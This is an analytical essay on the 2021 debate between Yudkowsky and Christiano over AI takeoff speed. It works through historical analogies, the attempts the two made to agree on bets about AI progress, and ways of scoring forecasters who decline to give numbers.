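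Neuron counts published by 2021 support Christiano's side of the argument about elephants. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but only about 6 billion are in its cerebral cortex, compared with about 16 billion in a person's. These counts weaken one of Yudkowsky's arguments but don't refute his account, because they don't explain why elephants never evolved a better cortex. Yudkowsky also said in the chat that his model didn't strictly require a major new algorithm between chimpanzees and people, although he expected many smaller changes. He suggested looking for mutations in brain-related genes and working out how old they are. This would test his model, and he said he would give it more priority if it could change many minds.

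### A causal model that was right in advance

Christiano asked Yudkowsky whether he knew of any case other than AI in which a surface trend broke because of a predictable deep change. Cotra remembered a financial example in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. In the comments, Wentworth suggested the Phillips curve, which is the best example in the dispute of a deep model being proved right early.

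In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips showed that, over almost a century, British wages had risen faster when unemployment was low. Other economists found a similar relation between unemployment and price inflation, and some thought a government could choose which combination of the two to have. US data from the 1960s seemed to confirm this. Unemployment fell from 6.7% in 1961 to 3.5% in 1969, while inflation rose from about 1% to 5.5%.

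In 1967, Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman (in a lecture published in 1968) each explained why the bargain wouldn't last. Workers and employers care about what wages will buy, so they allow for the inflation they expect. Unemployment is low when inflation is *higher than expected*. Once people expect the higher rate, they build it into their contracts, and the government needs still more inflation to keep unemployment low.

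Suppose that unemployment of 5% keeps inflation at whatever people expect, that each point of unemployment below 5% adds one point of inflation, and that people expect last year's rate to continue. A government that starts with stable prices and holds unemployment at 4% gets 1% inflation in the first year, which matches the fitted curve. Inflation then rises to 2%, 3% and 4% over the next three years, whereas someone reading the curve would expect it to stay at 1%.

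In 1975 American unemployment was 8.5% and inflation was about 9%. If the pattern of the 1960s had held, unemployment that high would have come with hardly any inflation. The rise in oil prices after 1973 explains part of this, so the break wasn't a pure test of Friedman and Phelps's theory. But they had predicted that the relation between unemployment and inflation would fail, and explained why, while most of the data still supported it. Friedman also guessed that the first effects of unexpected inflation last two to five years before they start to reverse.

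In 1976 Robert Lucas generalized the point, warning that a new policy can change the behaviour that economists have fitted their equations to. Forecasters can use his argument to judge when to distrust a curve, but economists still needed a model like Friedman's to replace it.

Friedman and Phelps could make an early prediction because the mechanism was already at work. People had expectations about inflation in 1967, and those expectations were rising. This is only partly true of Yudkowsky's model. AI was already helping people improve AI in 2021, if only slightly, so someone could try to measure that feedback. But by his account the core of generality was still missing, so it couldn't yet affect the data. The comparison therefore supports asking him for early predictions about self-improvement more than about generality.

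Wentworth, who mostly shared Yudkowsky's views, looked for a similar test for AI. He wanted an established trend whose underlying causes were about to change. He had heard that OpenAI would not make its next model, GPT-4, much bigger than GPT-3, and would look for improvements elsewhere. Someone who extended the trend in performance against size should expect a modest improvement. Wentworth expected a larger one, although he thought the result would be only moderate evidence.

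Another reader objected that OpenAI had indicated it would train GPT-4 with much more computing power even if the model stayed about the same size, so Christiano's method would also allow a big improvement. Outside estimates later put GPT-4's training compute at more than fifty times GPT-3's. The change the test required never happened, so GPT-4's success in 2023 didn't favour either view on these grounds.

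Wentworth also suggested that a forecaster who relies on an average may miss sudden changes in its parts. He had heard that GPT-3's overall performance improved smoothly during training, while its performance on a single task such as addition tended to go quickly from almost nothing to almost perfect. Christiano thought the jumps people saw in GPT-3's abilities were mostly artefacts of measurement, and a test that gives no credit for a nearly correct sum will produce some. Whether such jumps matter for takeoff depends on whether the ability to improve AI is more like a single task or the average of many. If it is more like a single task, *k* could jump while every broad index stayed smooth.

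### Hanson's demand for nearby tests

In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson asked for early evidence thirteen years before Christiano did, in a post titled *Test Near, Apply Far* (3 December). MinibearRex (2012) summarizes the post as advice to avoid inventing abstractions that deal only with faraway things, and to make sure that the ones you use "pay their rent here, or at least nearby."

Hanson promoted prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, and companies asked him if these could forecast the distant future. He said they could, but that anyone who doubted them should test them on questions with many similar forecasts and quick answers. Likewise, someone who invents a new kind of matter to explain the distant universe should ask where to find some nearby. He argued that inventing theories is far too easy, so people should apply them to remote subjects only after the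 theories have worked on familiar ones.

Hanson complained that Yudkowsky asked people to believe new abstractions that nobody else had examined. He preferred to borrow from fields such as the economics of growth, where hundreds of researchers had spent decades comparing ideas with each other and with data. He wanted someone to have vetted the ideas, even if they weren't proven. New abstractions didn't become more reliable if the subject was too unusual for existing ones.

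A reader objected that physics had often started with distant cases. Newton tested his theory of gravity on the Moon and planets, and Einstein's general relativity first succeeded by explaining the orbit of Mercury. But astronomers had measured those orbits precisely, so they were near in Hanson's sense, which depends on how much people know about a case rather than on its physical distance.

Yudkowsky asked Hanson in return whether chips would have improved faster if the computers of 1970 could have run a researcher as good as a human one, and which well-vetted abstraction could be used to answer that. Hanson pointed to his own paper, which he called crude, that used a simple growth model to study an economy with computers as workers. This was a fair answer, because economists had at least tested the basic form of such models on ordinary economies. But they hadn't tested the models with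 workers who keep getting smarter, which was the case Yudkowsky was asking about.

Yudkowsky's fuller reply, *Underconstrained Abstractions*, is a chapter in the book of his debate with Hanson. He said that, when possible, he did use ideas that people could check against history, for instance by comparing animals with large and small brains. But past data usually fit more than one abstraction, and these may lead to different predictions about the future.

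His example was a theory of economic growth that assumes people get new ideas by combining old ones, say three at a time. A hundred ideas then allow 161,700 combinations, so society will always have more ideas than people to explore them. If the theory fits the history of growth, this confirms at most that ideas were plentiful, not that they came from combinations, because any other theory with plentiful ideas would fit equally well.

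The argument is sound, and it applies to the toy model too. A year with *k* at 0.5 is consistent with both a steady climb and a jump the following week. But the argument gives Yudkowsky no advantage over Hanson. If the evidence fits several futures, a forecaster should spread belief among them and needs a further reason to favour the one with a jump. Testing an idea on familiar cases can't prove that it holds for unfamiliar ones, but it can eliminate ideas that fail even on the familiar cases, and Yudkowsky had offered few that such tests could eliminate.

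### Ngo's question about advance predictions

Ngo raised the same issue about another part of Yudkowsky's model. Yudkowsky thinks that any AI powerful enough to change the course of history will be what he calls a consequentialist, which MIRI explains as a process that searches through possible futures and picks those that score highly. He supported this with expected utility theory, in which a consistent agent weights the value of each outcome by its probability and chooses the action with the highest total.

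In the 14 September log on AI capability gains, Ngo began by claiming that Yudkowsky's early writing on self-improvement had relied too much on a powerful abstraction. He then asked what the theory of goal-directed agents had predicted *in advance*. Ngo thought people easily overestimate how strongly the data favour a theory that fits beautifully. Scientists guard against this by making predictions that could fail, and Ngo thought this was nearly the only safeguard that works, but Yudkowsky didn't seem worried about lacking such predictions.

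Yudkowsky answered that the theory did have successful predictions, even if they were about things people already knew. He considered it quite enough for his purposes that people roughly weigh outcomes by how likely and how attractive they are. He also said that people had used the lack of advance predictions as an excuse to reject evolution. In his older essay *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, he had argued that probability theory makes no distinction between predicting a fact and explaining it afterwards. He called the rule that theories should make advance predictions "a moral custom and not a theorem", which scientists need because they tend to adjust their theories once they know the answer.

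He is right about the mathematics. If a theory implied a fact all along, the fact supports it equally well no matter when somebody notices the connection. But the custom exists because it is hard to tell what a theory really implied, especially when its inventor describes it in words and is the main person who applies it. He concedes in the same essay that Darwin's successors often went badly wrong when they reasoned from Darwin's theory without more careful tests.

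Evolution also supports Yudkowsky's argument less well than he suggests, because Darwin used the theory to make advance predictions early on. In 1862 he examined an orchid from Madagascar that keeps its nectar at the bottom of a tube almost 30 cm long, and predicted that a moth with a tongue of matching length must live there. Naturalists described such a moth in 1903.

Wentworth later offered something similar for expected utility. A bacterium needs several chemicals and can often convert one into another and back. If it uses its resources efficiently, it shouldn't waste energy converting them in a circle. More generally, it should be possible to assign a value to each chemical so that the cell suppresses any reaction that loses value. Wentworth didn't know of any experiments on this, so it was an advance prediction. This is the kind of nearby test that Hanson wanted. However, a successful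 result would show only that evolution makes cells efficient, and drawing conclusions from that about an AI's goals would require a large further inference.

In a 4 October log about scientific reasoning, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether, between about 2008 and 2015, he had made any predictions of what AI would be able to do before it became fully general. Yudkowsky said that none in particular came to mind, and that under his model he wouldn't expect to know this, except in rare cases where something was predictable.

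Just before that, Ngo had asked whether GPT-3's abilities favoured Christiano's view over Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky said they were some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, because Amodei seemed to have made something like an advance prediction of them. This didn't convince Yudkowsky that a vastly larger GPT would equal a human being. But he evidently thought that forecasters deserve more trust after a correct prediction, so he couldn't consistently treat Ngo's question as a mere demand for modesty.

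His older views did imply things about the years before takeoff, and some of those implications turned out to be wrong. He told Christiano that he had been wrong about 2015 to 2020, when events went further from Hanson's expectations than he had expected. He took the error as a sign that reality was even more extreme than his model. Someone else could take it as a sign that the model was unreliable about how AI develops, whichever direction it erred in.

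### Global warming and *Homo erectus*

Yudkowsky's sharpest answer to all these requests came on 21 September. Christiano had asked why a self-contained civilisation of AIs would make almost no progress and then suddenly make a great deal. To Yudkowsky this sounded like asking for predictions about global warming "at the Homo erectus level". *Homo erectus* was an early human species that appeared almost two million years ago. Its descendants would change the climate, but it had no measurable effect on the climate itself.

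Later that day he argued that someone who reasoned like Christiano five million years ago, or one million, would have dismissed the idea that brains could overtake evolution. Even 20,000 years ago, such a person would have pointed out that people could eat only as much as their surroundings provided, and that their handaxes were crude compared with a liver or a wasp's sting.

Christiano said he didn't understand the objection, and he disputed the history. He said brains had been growing unusually fast for millions of years, and human culture had been developing quickly for hundreds of thousands. He thought that by 20,000 years ago an observer could have seen that things were speeding up and that an enormous change was only tens of thousands of years away. Yudkowsky doubted that he could have predicted this himself without having seen the future or any other planets. Christiano agreed that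 predicting where the change would stop was much harder.

Both men already knew what had happened, so neither account of a prehistoric forecaster is worth much. But the retort is right that some requests for early predictions are unreasonable. The effects of a process at its end may not appear on a smaller scale at its beginning, so Yudkowsky shouldn't have to predict AI revenues in 2025 merely because he expects AI to overpower humanity eventually.

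An observer of *Homo erectus* should still have been able to predict something, because the species was already unusual in ways that bear on general intelligence. Its brain was about twice the size of a chimpanzee's, and it made stone tools to a regular design. It or a close relative was living in the Caucasus 1.8 million years ago, and it later reached China and Java, whereas chimpanzees never left the forests and woodlands of Africa. An observer with a good theory of generality could have predicted that the species would keep moving into places where its ancestors couldn't live, though he couldn't have derived global warming from that theory.

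The equivalent for AI is how well each new system handles problems unlike those in its training. In 2021 Yudkowsky thought GPT-3's shallow patterns didn't generalise much beyond its training data. He said that if systems like it stopped improving until somebody found a new design, this would be a sign, visible before takeoff, that apes and people differ in quality, not just size.

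## Looking for a bet both sides will take

Nobody could bet on this sign, because Yudkowsky gave it no date and no probability. To bet, two people must give different odds on the same event, agree on how to tell whether it has happened, and learn the answer while it still matters. Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for such an event in four conversations in September 2021, with help from Cotra and Shulman in the later ones.

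Christiano thought it should be easy to find a bet. He offered to bet on benchmark scores, robotics, wages, the price of computing power, or what language models would earn in two, five or ten years, and he let Yudkowsky choose something else. They had not agreed on a bet by the end of the month.

### Income and economic growth

On the first night, Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed how much income Codex, which OpenAI had released a month earlier, would bring in. Christiano expected its income to climb quickly to some level below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky had no forecast of his own, so he offered to bet on "literally anything else but that". This would have been a poor bet for Christiano, since income almost never matches a forecast exactly. Christiano instead wanted to name a figure and bet on whether income would end up over or under it.

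But they disagreed more about the shape of the curve than its height. Yudkowsky suggested that Christiano should win if income followed a smooth exponential and that he himself should win if it was jumpier. Neither would win if Codex stagnated for five years. He asked how they would measure jumpiness, and they didn't find an answer that night. They also saw two ways the bet would be unfair to Yudkowsky. Programmers take time to adopt a new tool, so income could rise smoothly even if the tool's abilities jumped. Competition could also keep earnings low, however useful the tool became.

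Two months later, in the comments, Christiano came up with a usable measure of jumpiness. He guessed that machine translation was worth about $100 million a year, and gave about a 60% chance that most of its future growth, counted in doublings, would come in years when its value less than tripled. Suppose the value grows to $6.4 billion, which takes six doublings. His prediction would hold if it doubled once a year, but fail if four of the six doublings came in a single year. Yudkowsky replied that use of translation might jump without anyone being able to charge much for it, and didn't give his own probability.

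Regulation was a bigger obstacle. Christiano concluded from the first night that Yudkowsky didn't expect anyone to come out of nowhere with a very profitable AI, even if somebody could do so with one that ends the world. This meant they couldn't use revenue, Christiano's normal measure of whether an advance was important. He had wanted to use it because it avoids arguments about whether anyone had been trying hard at, say, computer Go.

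A week later, Shulman and Yudkowsky argued about how much regulation would limit AI's effect on the economy. Shulman went through the American economy industry by industry. Manufacturing was worth trillions of dollars, and robotic factories were legal. Warehouses faced few rules. Software was worth nearly half a trillion, and companies could write it almost however they liked. Yudkowsky answered that the same optimistic reasoning in early 2020 would have predicted that some country would quickly build Covid vaccine factories and sell doses without waiting for American regulators. Shulman replied that drugs are in the most heavily regulated tenth of the economy, and that past growth figures already include a normal amount of stupidity.

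Shulman's list suggests a way around the problem, because regulation is a good reason for Yudkowsky not to bet on world output but a weak reason not to bet on income from software. He partly conceded this on the first night, when he said that if he bet on a jump in income, he would choose something relatively unregulated, like Codex.

Christiano also proposed betting on whether the world economy would grow by 10% in a single year before any AI catastrophe. He thought this was very likely, while Yudkowsky thought such growth would be hard to achieve. They would have needed to exclude rebounds from recessions, since 10% growth after a pandemic year of zero growth wouldn't mean much. The bigger problem was that Christiano would win as soon as the growth happened, but Yudkowsky would have to wait for the catastrophe.

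A deadline wouldn't have helped much. Christiano's view didn't commit him to 10% growth by any particular year, so if 2035 passed without it, he could reasonably say that AI was taking longer than he had expected.

People can bet money on a catastrophe if one side pays in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. Yudkowsky called the bet kind of a joke, but paying in advance works because he can spend his winnings before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Christiano were still better off betting their credibility. A prepaid bet doesn't help anyone else decide whom to believe, since the public learns the answer too late, and Christiano noted that betting money would make him consider how much it would be worth to him in each future.

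Shah, who commented on the talk with Shulman, concluded that Yudkowsky and Christiano couldn't really make a bet that would resolve before the end, because they agreed on basically everything until the general intelligence Yudkowsky expected appeared. I think this goes too far, because Yudkowsky also expected sudden improvements in AI to be more common than Christiano did, including in the years before takeoff, and people can count those improvements.

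### Benchmarks and human levels

On 21 September, Christiano and colleagues turned to tests of AI ability. Cotra suggested MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. Christiano said he would mostly look at how fast scores rose with model size and how much bigger companies would make their models. He would also allow for hard problems, on which scores can stay flat for a while and then rise.

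Cotra was surprised that Yudkowsky wouldn't bet on a faster rise than this method implied. She asked whether he was worried about relying on a single benchmark, and whether he would accept six. Yudkowsky said he would first want to know that Christiano's forecast differed from his own. With two years of data on a benchmark, he wouldn't necessarily expect the trend to break, and he thought they both defaulted to superforecasters' standard techniques. He said he could get a forecast of that kind by asking a superforecaster.

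This made it hard to find questions on which they would give different odds, even where their theories differed. When Christiano offered to bet against superforecasters on AI, Yudkowsky was interested, but nobody in the chat knew what superforecasters had predicted about it. Yudkowsky also decided that learning to beat them in particular fields wasn't worth his time, even if it would gain him prestige.

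Cotra tried again the next day. She asked whether a language model with 10 trillion parameters (its adjustable numbers) would do worse than scaling laws predicted. These laws are curves that researchers had fitted to relate a model's performance to its size. Yudkowsky worried that people would adjust the meaning of "size" afterwards, since they could count parameters, the operations used in training, or those operations with a penalty for low precision. Shulman replied that the scaling experiments had kept the model's design fixed. That answers the objection, as long as the bet specifies the same design.

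Yudkowsky was also cautious because he wouldn't have been very surprised if GPT-4's benchmark scores followed the graph and yet it didn't seem much smarter than GPT-3 in conversation. Shulman expected people's impressions to keep improving along with the scores. They could have bet on this by asking a panel to compare the two models, and Cotra did suggest betting on how much sense a model's writing made to people. Yudkowsky thought human judgment would be harder for companies to game than a benchmark, but also much harder to measure and bet on.

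The same disagreement about what to measure came up in the comments on the first log. A reader plotted language models' scores on an old test of predicting text and found that GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the trend. Gwern Branwen objected that hardly anyone cared about this score. He said people were impressed because GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples, and he didn't think anyone had predicted at what score that ability would appear. Yudkowsky said this was part of why he had trouble betting with Christiano. He compared it to wanting to know when humans would land on the Moon and being offered a smooth graph of their brain sizes.

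Christiano replied that Yudkowsky could propose another measure, and that he would be sceptical if Yudkowsky couldn't think of one. Asking for a measure is reasonable when people can already describe the ability, such as translating a novel well, but less reasonable for abilities that nobody has thought of yet, which are the ones Yudkowsky most expected to matter.

Yudkowsky did offer one prediction himself, that AI would pass through the human range faster with each new task. To test it, they needed a scale with human levels marked on it, as in chess. Christiano suggested using wages, and asking how long AI would take to go from doing a $50,000 engineer's job to doing a $500,000 engineer's. Yudkowsky thought this measure favoured him, but noted that a chess program plays the whole game while Codex did only part of a programmer's job. Christiano then offered to estimate how long AI would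 take to go from median high-school student to Olympiad medallist, and to let Yudkowsky bet against his estimate.

They never got to the numbers. In the next conversation, Yudkowsky told Christiano and colleagues that if Christiano forecast that the transitions would keep getting shorter, he would answer, "No that is MY trend, you don't get to follow it". He wanted Christiano to predict that the transitions would stay the same length, which Christiano had never claimed. If Yudkowsky expected months where Christiano expected years, he could have said so, and they would have had a bet. They did eventually give different odds on an Olympiad medal, in November.

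### A basket of trends

Yudkowsky's best reason for not naming a trend that would break was that he didn't know which one would. He said he couldn't have predicted in 2015 that Go programs would jump ahead of their trend. Someone who expects more jumps than other people do, but doesn't know where, should therefore bet on many trends together.

He proposed doing this with options. Suppose Christiano sells a contract that pays $100 if a certain trend breaks upward. If he thinks the chance is 5% and Yudkowsky thinks it is 15%, the contract is worth $5 to Christiano and $15 to Yudkowsky, so both should be happy to trade at $10. They could trade ten such contracts on different trends without either of them knowing which trend will break. Yudkowsky would pay $100 and expect to get $150 back, while Christiano would expect to pay out only $50.

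They didn't agree on odds. Yudkowsky argued that if Christiano thought the world would behave smoothly at the end, he should offer long odds against wild behaviour now. Christiano and Cotra didn't see why, since Christiano would base his odds on how often such things had jumped in the past, as Yudkowsky would. In the comments, Christiano said he hoped they could collect five events to which he gave 5% and Yudkowsky gave 20%, and that he would get some credit if none of them happened.

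Here is how a basket of ten trends would work if one forecaster gave each of them a 5% chance of breaking upward and the other gave each 15%, and if the trends were independent:

| Trends that break | Probability if each has a 5% chance | Probability if each has a 15% chance | Forecast favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20% | 5%, by 3 to 1 |
| 1 | 32% | 35% | 15%, by 1.1 to 1 |
| 2 | 7% | 28% | 15%, by 3.7 to 1 |
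| 3 | 1% | 13% | 15%, by 12 to 1 |

The last column gives the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one forecaster gave to the outcome divided by the probability the other gave it. If no trend breaks, someone who had trusted both forecasters equally should think the 5% forecaster is three times as likely to be right as the 15% forecaster. One break is almost no evidence either way, because both forecasters thought it about equally likely. Three breaks are strong evidence for the 15% forecaster.

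Ten trends may not be enough, since even if 15% is correct, there is a one in five chance that none of them will break. If 5% is correct, about sixty trends would be needed to reach odds of 20 to 1 on average. The trends should also come from different fields. A single invention like the transformer could improve ten language benchmarks together, making them count as little more than one trend. If all ten always moved together, a year with no breaks would favour the 5% forecaster by only 1.1 to 1, instead of 3 to 1.

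Christiano told Yudkowsky he would bet if Yudkowsky could suggest any way to quantify how much would break upward. Cotra offered to find someone to compile the benchmarks. Yudkowsky accepted the idea in principle but doubted they could agree on terms. He was nervous about how Christiano would define a break, and he expected companies to target popular benchmarks, which would keep those benchmarks on trend. He said he might not take such a bet himself, but that other people might be surprised by how unpredictable a world Christiano's odds implied.

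I think the basket was their best idea for betting without knowing where the next jump would come. They could have worked out how to define it, and Yudkowsky's concern about popular benchmarks is a reason to choose less popular ones. But they also needed numbers from Yudkowsky, who told Christiano, "I don't think I know numbers."

### Two proposals that came closer

Later in September, Yudkowsky suggested a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis as the kind of event that might come long before an economic boom. Christiano gave a one in three chance that AI would prove it before the world economy was growing steadily at 7% a year. He guessed that Yudkowsky's figure was over 90%.

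Yudkowsky said he was mostly confident that the growth wouldn't come. He gave the proof itself only a 65% chance of coming before the end of the world if AI took a relatively long time, and 40% if the end came within about five years. Before betting at 80%, he wanted an estimate of when growth might reach 7% without much help from AI. If he had settled on 80%, an early proof would have favoured him by 2.4 to 1. He never settled on a figure, so this proposal didn't become a bet either.

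The other proposal was about how much a single idea can achieve. Christiano said he would be surprised if a clever innovation helped more than spending four times as much on computing power. Yudkowsky asked whether the transformer had exceeded that. Christiano checked the original paper and found that the transformer had been equivalent to about 100 times more computing power for translating English to German, and about 10 times more for English to French. The size of the gain surprised him, and he counted it as evidence against his view, but he expected such gains to shrink as more people worked on a problem.

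They then came close to a test when Christiano said it would count significantly against his view if DeepMind matched Google Brain's translation quality the following year with a tenth of the computing power. Yudkowsky thought such gains were much more likely than Christiano did. But he also expected new methods to do things that the old ones couldn't do with any reasonable amount of computing power, and that kind of gain is harder to express as a multiple.

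To see what could go wrong, they imagined that DeepMind released an excellent translation system in 2023. They would have to know how much computing power it used in training, compare it with a rival from the same year, and decide whether enough people had been working on translation. Yudkowsky doubted that companies would publish the figures for their most expensive models. The conversation ended before either gave odds.

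This proposal deserved more work than any other they considered that month. It was about whether AI improves through a few big ideas or many small ones. That question matters for takeoff on both their views, and regulators couldn't affect the result of the bet.

### Stating expectations aloud

On 21 September, Yudkowsky suggested an easier option, which was to discuss where they thought AI was going over the next three years and have somebody review what they had said at the end of that time. If one of them gave the other's prediction a thumbs-up and it came true, it wouldn't count in favour of either. Yudkowsky admitted that this was less virtuous than making bets that could be neatly resolved. Cotra wanted to use a spreadsheet, but Yudkowsky feared it would never get filled in and thought they could pay someone to turn the chat into one later.

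Yudkowsky and Christiano soon found that they were influencing each other's estimates. Christiano said he would be a bit surprised if automating a factory cut its costs by only half as much as one would calculate on paper. Yudkowsky wished he had been asked for his own figure first, because he couldn't put Christiano's out of his mind. They started hiding their numbers behind spoiler tags. Yudkowsky then guessed that Christiano's hidden figure for spending on AI would be something shocking like $10 trillion. Christiano hadn't yet given an estimate for the whole project of building transformative AI, and he gave one of about $10 trillion after reading this guess.

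Yudkowsky also thought that once spending on a single AI project passed $50 billion, an outsider should start to weakly suspect that Christiano was right. He estimated that spending of $10 trillion was perhaps 20 times as likely under Christiano's view as under his own. If spending reached that level, someone who began with equal trust in both views should be about 95% confident in Christiano's.

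Results that would favour Yudkowsky were harder to find. Christiano suggested slow growth of the AI industry, or AI that looked very smart but added little value. Shulman suggested huge kinks in the graphs of AI's progress on programming or problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, if they came from one discovery rather than more spending. Yudkowsky agreed that such kinks were more likely on his view, but he didn't predict them for the next three years in particular.

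The substitute gave later readers something to check, but without probabilities a thumbs-up can hide a disagreement. Two people may both "expect" an event when one thinks it 95% likely and the other 60%. If it doesn't happen, the second forecaster has done better, having given that outcome a 40% chance, eight times the first forecaster's 5%. This difference would not be counted under the thumbs-up rule.

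### How to design a better test

Someone repeating the exercise now could start by choosing several dozen measures from different fields. Some should be scores on established tests, some human judgments, and a few should track the computing power needed to match an old result. Both forecasters need to agree on a date, a source and an exact version for each measure. Otherwise a change of tasks, like the one METR made, could turn some near misses into upward breaks.

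For each measure, the forecaster who expects smooth progress can then state a level that he thinks it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Any result above this level counts as an upward break. The other forecaster only has to say what share of the measures will break upward, so he doesn't need to predict any particular one. The first forecaster can extrapolate any trend he likes, including one the other considers his own.

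He could cheat by setting the levels absurdly high. To discourage this, he should also publish the result he considers most likely, so that readers can see how wide a range he needs. A very wide range would partly concede the other side's point that AI is unpredictable. Both sides should submit their numbers before seeing each other's and before any results come in. Christiano and Yudkowsky had done neither when EfficientZero appeared.

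The two sides should also choose a neutral judge for doubtful cases at the start. The rules should say what happens if a company doesn't publish its computing costs or a benchmark shuts down. If the judge drops every such case, the remaining sample may favour one side, for instance because companies are most secretive about their biggest advances.

Finally, each forecaster should say in advance how much the result would change their mind about takeoff, because someone can be right about how often trends break and still be wrong about takeoff. Suppose a forecaster thinks trends break at a rate of either 15% or 5%. They give the higher rate a 60% chance if a fast takeoff is coming and a 30% chance if a gradual one is. Three breaks in a basket of ten trends would then favour the higher rate by 12 to 1, but a fast takeoff by only about 1.8 to 1. No breaks would favour a gradual takeoff by about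 1.3 to 1. Forecasters who think trend breaks are more closely connected to takeoff speed should publish their own figures before the test, since afterwards the loser will be tempted to say that the connection was weak.

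## Judging a forecaster who declines to predict

Tests like these need numbers from both forecasters, and Yudkowsky gave very few. Christiano held this against him, while Yudkowsky thought he had no obligation to forecast years he didn't claim to understand. They conflated four things a forecaster can do: not know something, know it but not say it, claim credit afterwards for predicting it, and criticize other people's forecasts.

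Suppose an inspector examines an old roof but doesn't predict which winter it will collapse, either because she doesn't know or because she keeps her guess to herself. After it collapses, she may say that she saw it coming, or that other inspectors always miss roofs like this one. Nobody should blame her for not knowing, and she may have a good reason to keep quiet. But she can't fairly take credit for a warning she never gave, and she can't show that the other inspectors did worse without knowing what they forecast.

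In 2021, Yudkowsky said he didn't know which trends would break, and he kept his ideas about the missing AI design to himself. He also said that history had favoured him over Hanson since their debate, and that people who believe essays like Christiano's had been caught "flatfooted" by AlphaGo and GPT-3.

### What Christiano thought Yudkowsky owed

Christiano objected mainly to the word "flatfooted". When he and Yudkowsky returned to betting later in September, Christiano said he had offered to bet on anything largely because Yudkowsky kept saying that reality surprises people like him. He could still accept a disagreement only about the end, but someone who says a way of reasoning fails in practice should be willing to bet on a case where it will fail.

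Yudkowsky then softened his complaint. He said that when he tried Christiano's style of reasoning himself, it explained the past badly, and he couldn't see why it gave one answer instead of another. Christiano replied that Yudkowsky could still name a future question that this reasoning would get wrong when he used it. Christiano would then either explain how Yudkowsky was misapplying it or take the bet. This was a modest request, because Yudkowsky could have met it without using his own theory of intelligence.

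In his conversation with Yudkowsky on 21 September, Christiano had already said that if their methods agreed on every question before the end, neither method could have the better record. He was right, since two people who make identical forecasts will be wrong about the same things.

AlphaGo shows how this applies to Yudkowsky, who had agreed with the 20% forecast he remembered. He became nervous as the match approached and advised a friend to buy out of a bet on it, but he says he did so because he had started to feel incompetent, not because he had decided AlphaGo would win. If a 20% forecast means people were unprepared for the result, then he was unprepared too.

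Yudkowsky and Christiano continued the argument in November, in the comments on the first log. Christiano wrote there that he constantly saw things that looked like evidence for Yudkowsky's view, such as AI papers reporting surprisingly large gains or laboratories failing to invest in bigger models, but that he saw more evidence on the other side. He wanted forecasts on the record because otherwise, in five years, he and Yudkowsky would both say that hindsight had proved them right.

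Christiano also argued that Yudkowsky's doubts implied a forecast. Yudkowsky believed that after any surprise, somebody can find a measure that had been rising smoothly all along, though nobody could have picked it out beforehand. Christiano answered that if so, Yudkowsky must think a break in any trend that a gradualist expects to stay smooth is more likely than the gradualist does. Christiano could name trends, and Yudkowsky could say how much more likely he thought a break was in each. Yudkowsky's estimates might be rough, but they can't be the same as Christiano's, because then the complaint that gradualists expect too much smoothness wouldn't apply to anything before takeoff.

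Cotra questioned whether Yudkowsky was more uncertain than Christiano. When the three talked on 21 September, she told Yudkowsky that expecting powerful AI soon was a narrower claim than Christiano's. Someone who knew only that it would arrive within a century would give each decade a 10% chance. A forecaster needs knowledge, or at least a strong opinion, to put most of the probability on the next decade or two.

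One of her examples was wrong. She thought Yudkowsky gave doom by 2030 a chance of more than two in three, but Bensinger later added a note that this figure came from a misunderstanding. She also mentioned the bet with Caplan, which is weak evidence because its terms resemble an ordinary loan. Borrowing $100 and repaying $200, adjusted for inflation, thirteen years later amounts to about 5.5% interest a year, and some people would borrow at that rate without expecting the world to end.

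Her general point holds, but it doesn't give Christiano everything he wanted. People can have a firm opinion about when something will arrive without knowing what will happen on the way. But they can't call the date mere ignorance, and the passing years slowly test it. If one person gives takeoff a 50% chance by some year and another gives it 10%, reaching that year without a takeoff favours the sceptic by 90 to 50, or 1.8 to 1.

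### Yudkowsky's reasons for saying little

Yudkowsky's first defence was that he didn't know, and wide uncertainty is often the honest answer. He thought claiming any knowledge of the future was daring enough, and he saw no virtue in inventing opinions about the next few years to match his opinions about the eventual outcome.

But people can score wide uncertainty too. Suppose two people forecast the result of a test marked out of 100. One gives an 80% chance to the range from 60 to 70, and the other gives the same chance to the range from 50 to 90. If they spread their probability evenly inside and outside these ranges, a result of 65 favours the narrow forecast by 4 to 1, and a result of 85 favours the wide one by 9 to 1. The person with the wide range didn't have to say whether the result would be high or low.

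Yudkowsky's next defence was that Christiano didn't need an opponent. On the first night, they discussed Nvidia, whose chips train most AI systems. Christiano predicted that competition would erode its prices and that its shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. He had lost a similar bet the year before, when his semiconductor shares rose 50% and Nvidia's rose 70%. Yudkowsky had no view on Nvidia, but he said a wise reader should be impressed if Christiano beat the market, because "there are bets you can win without my having to bet against you". Christiano told him he was welcome to make a counter-prediction, but that if he didn't, he couldn't later say that reality had proved him right.

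In the comments, Yudkowsky invited Christiano to write up his view of the next five years and get credit for it even if nobody disagreed. He thought he could do the same in macroeconomics, where he believed he knew more than most people around him, and he had tried but had a pile of unfinished drafts. He also told Christiano that being unsurprised by GPT-3 in retrospect wasn't enough, and that Christiano needed to have said so beforehand, ideally in public. Christiano was applying the same standard to Yudkowsky, and it is equally fair to apply it to Christiano.

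But Christiano had a good reason for wanting a second set of numbers. He asked what he would learn if he published forecasts for twenty strange events and two of them happened. Without Yudkowsky's forecasts for the same events, nobody could tell which of them the result supported. Suppose Christiano had given each event a 5% chance. The result would favour Yudkowsky by 1.5 to 1 if Yudkowsky had given each event 10%. It would favour Christiano by 1.4 to 1 if Yudkowsky had said 20%, and by almost 7 to 1 if Yudkowsky had said 30%.

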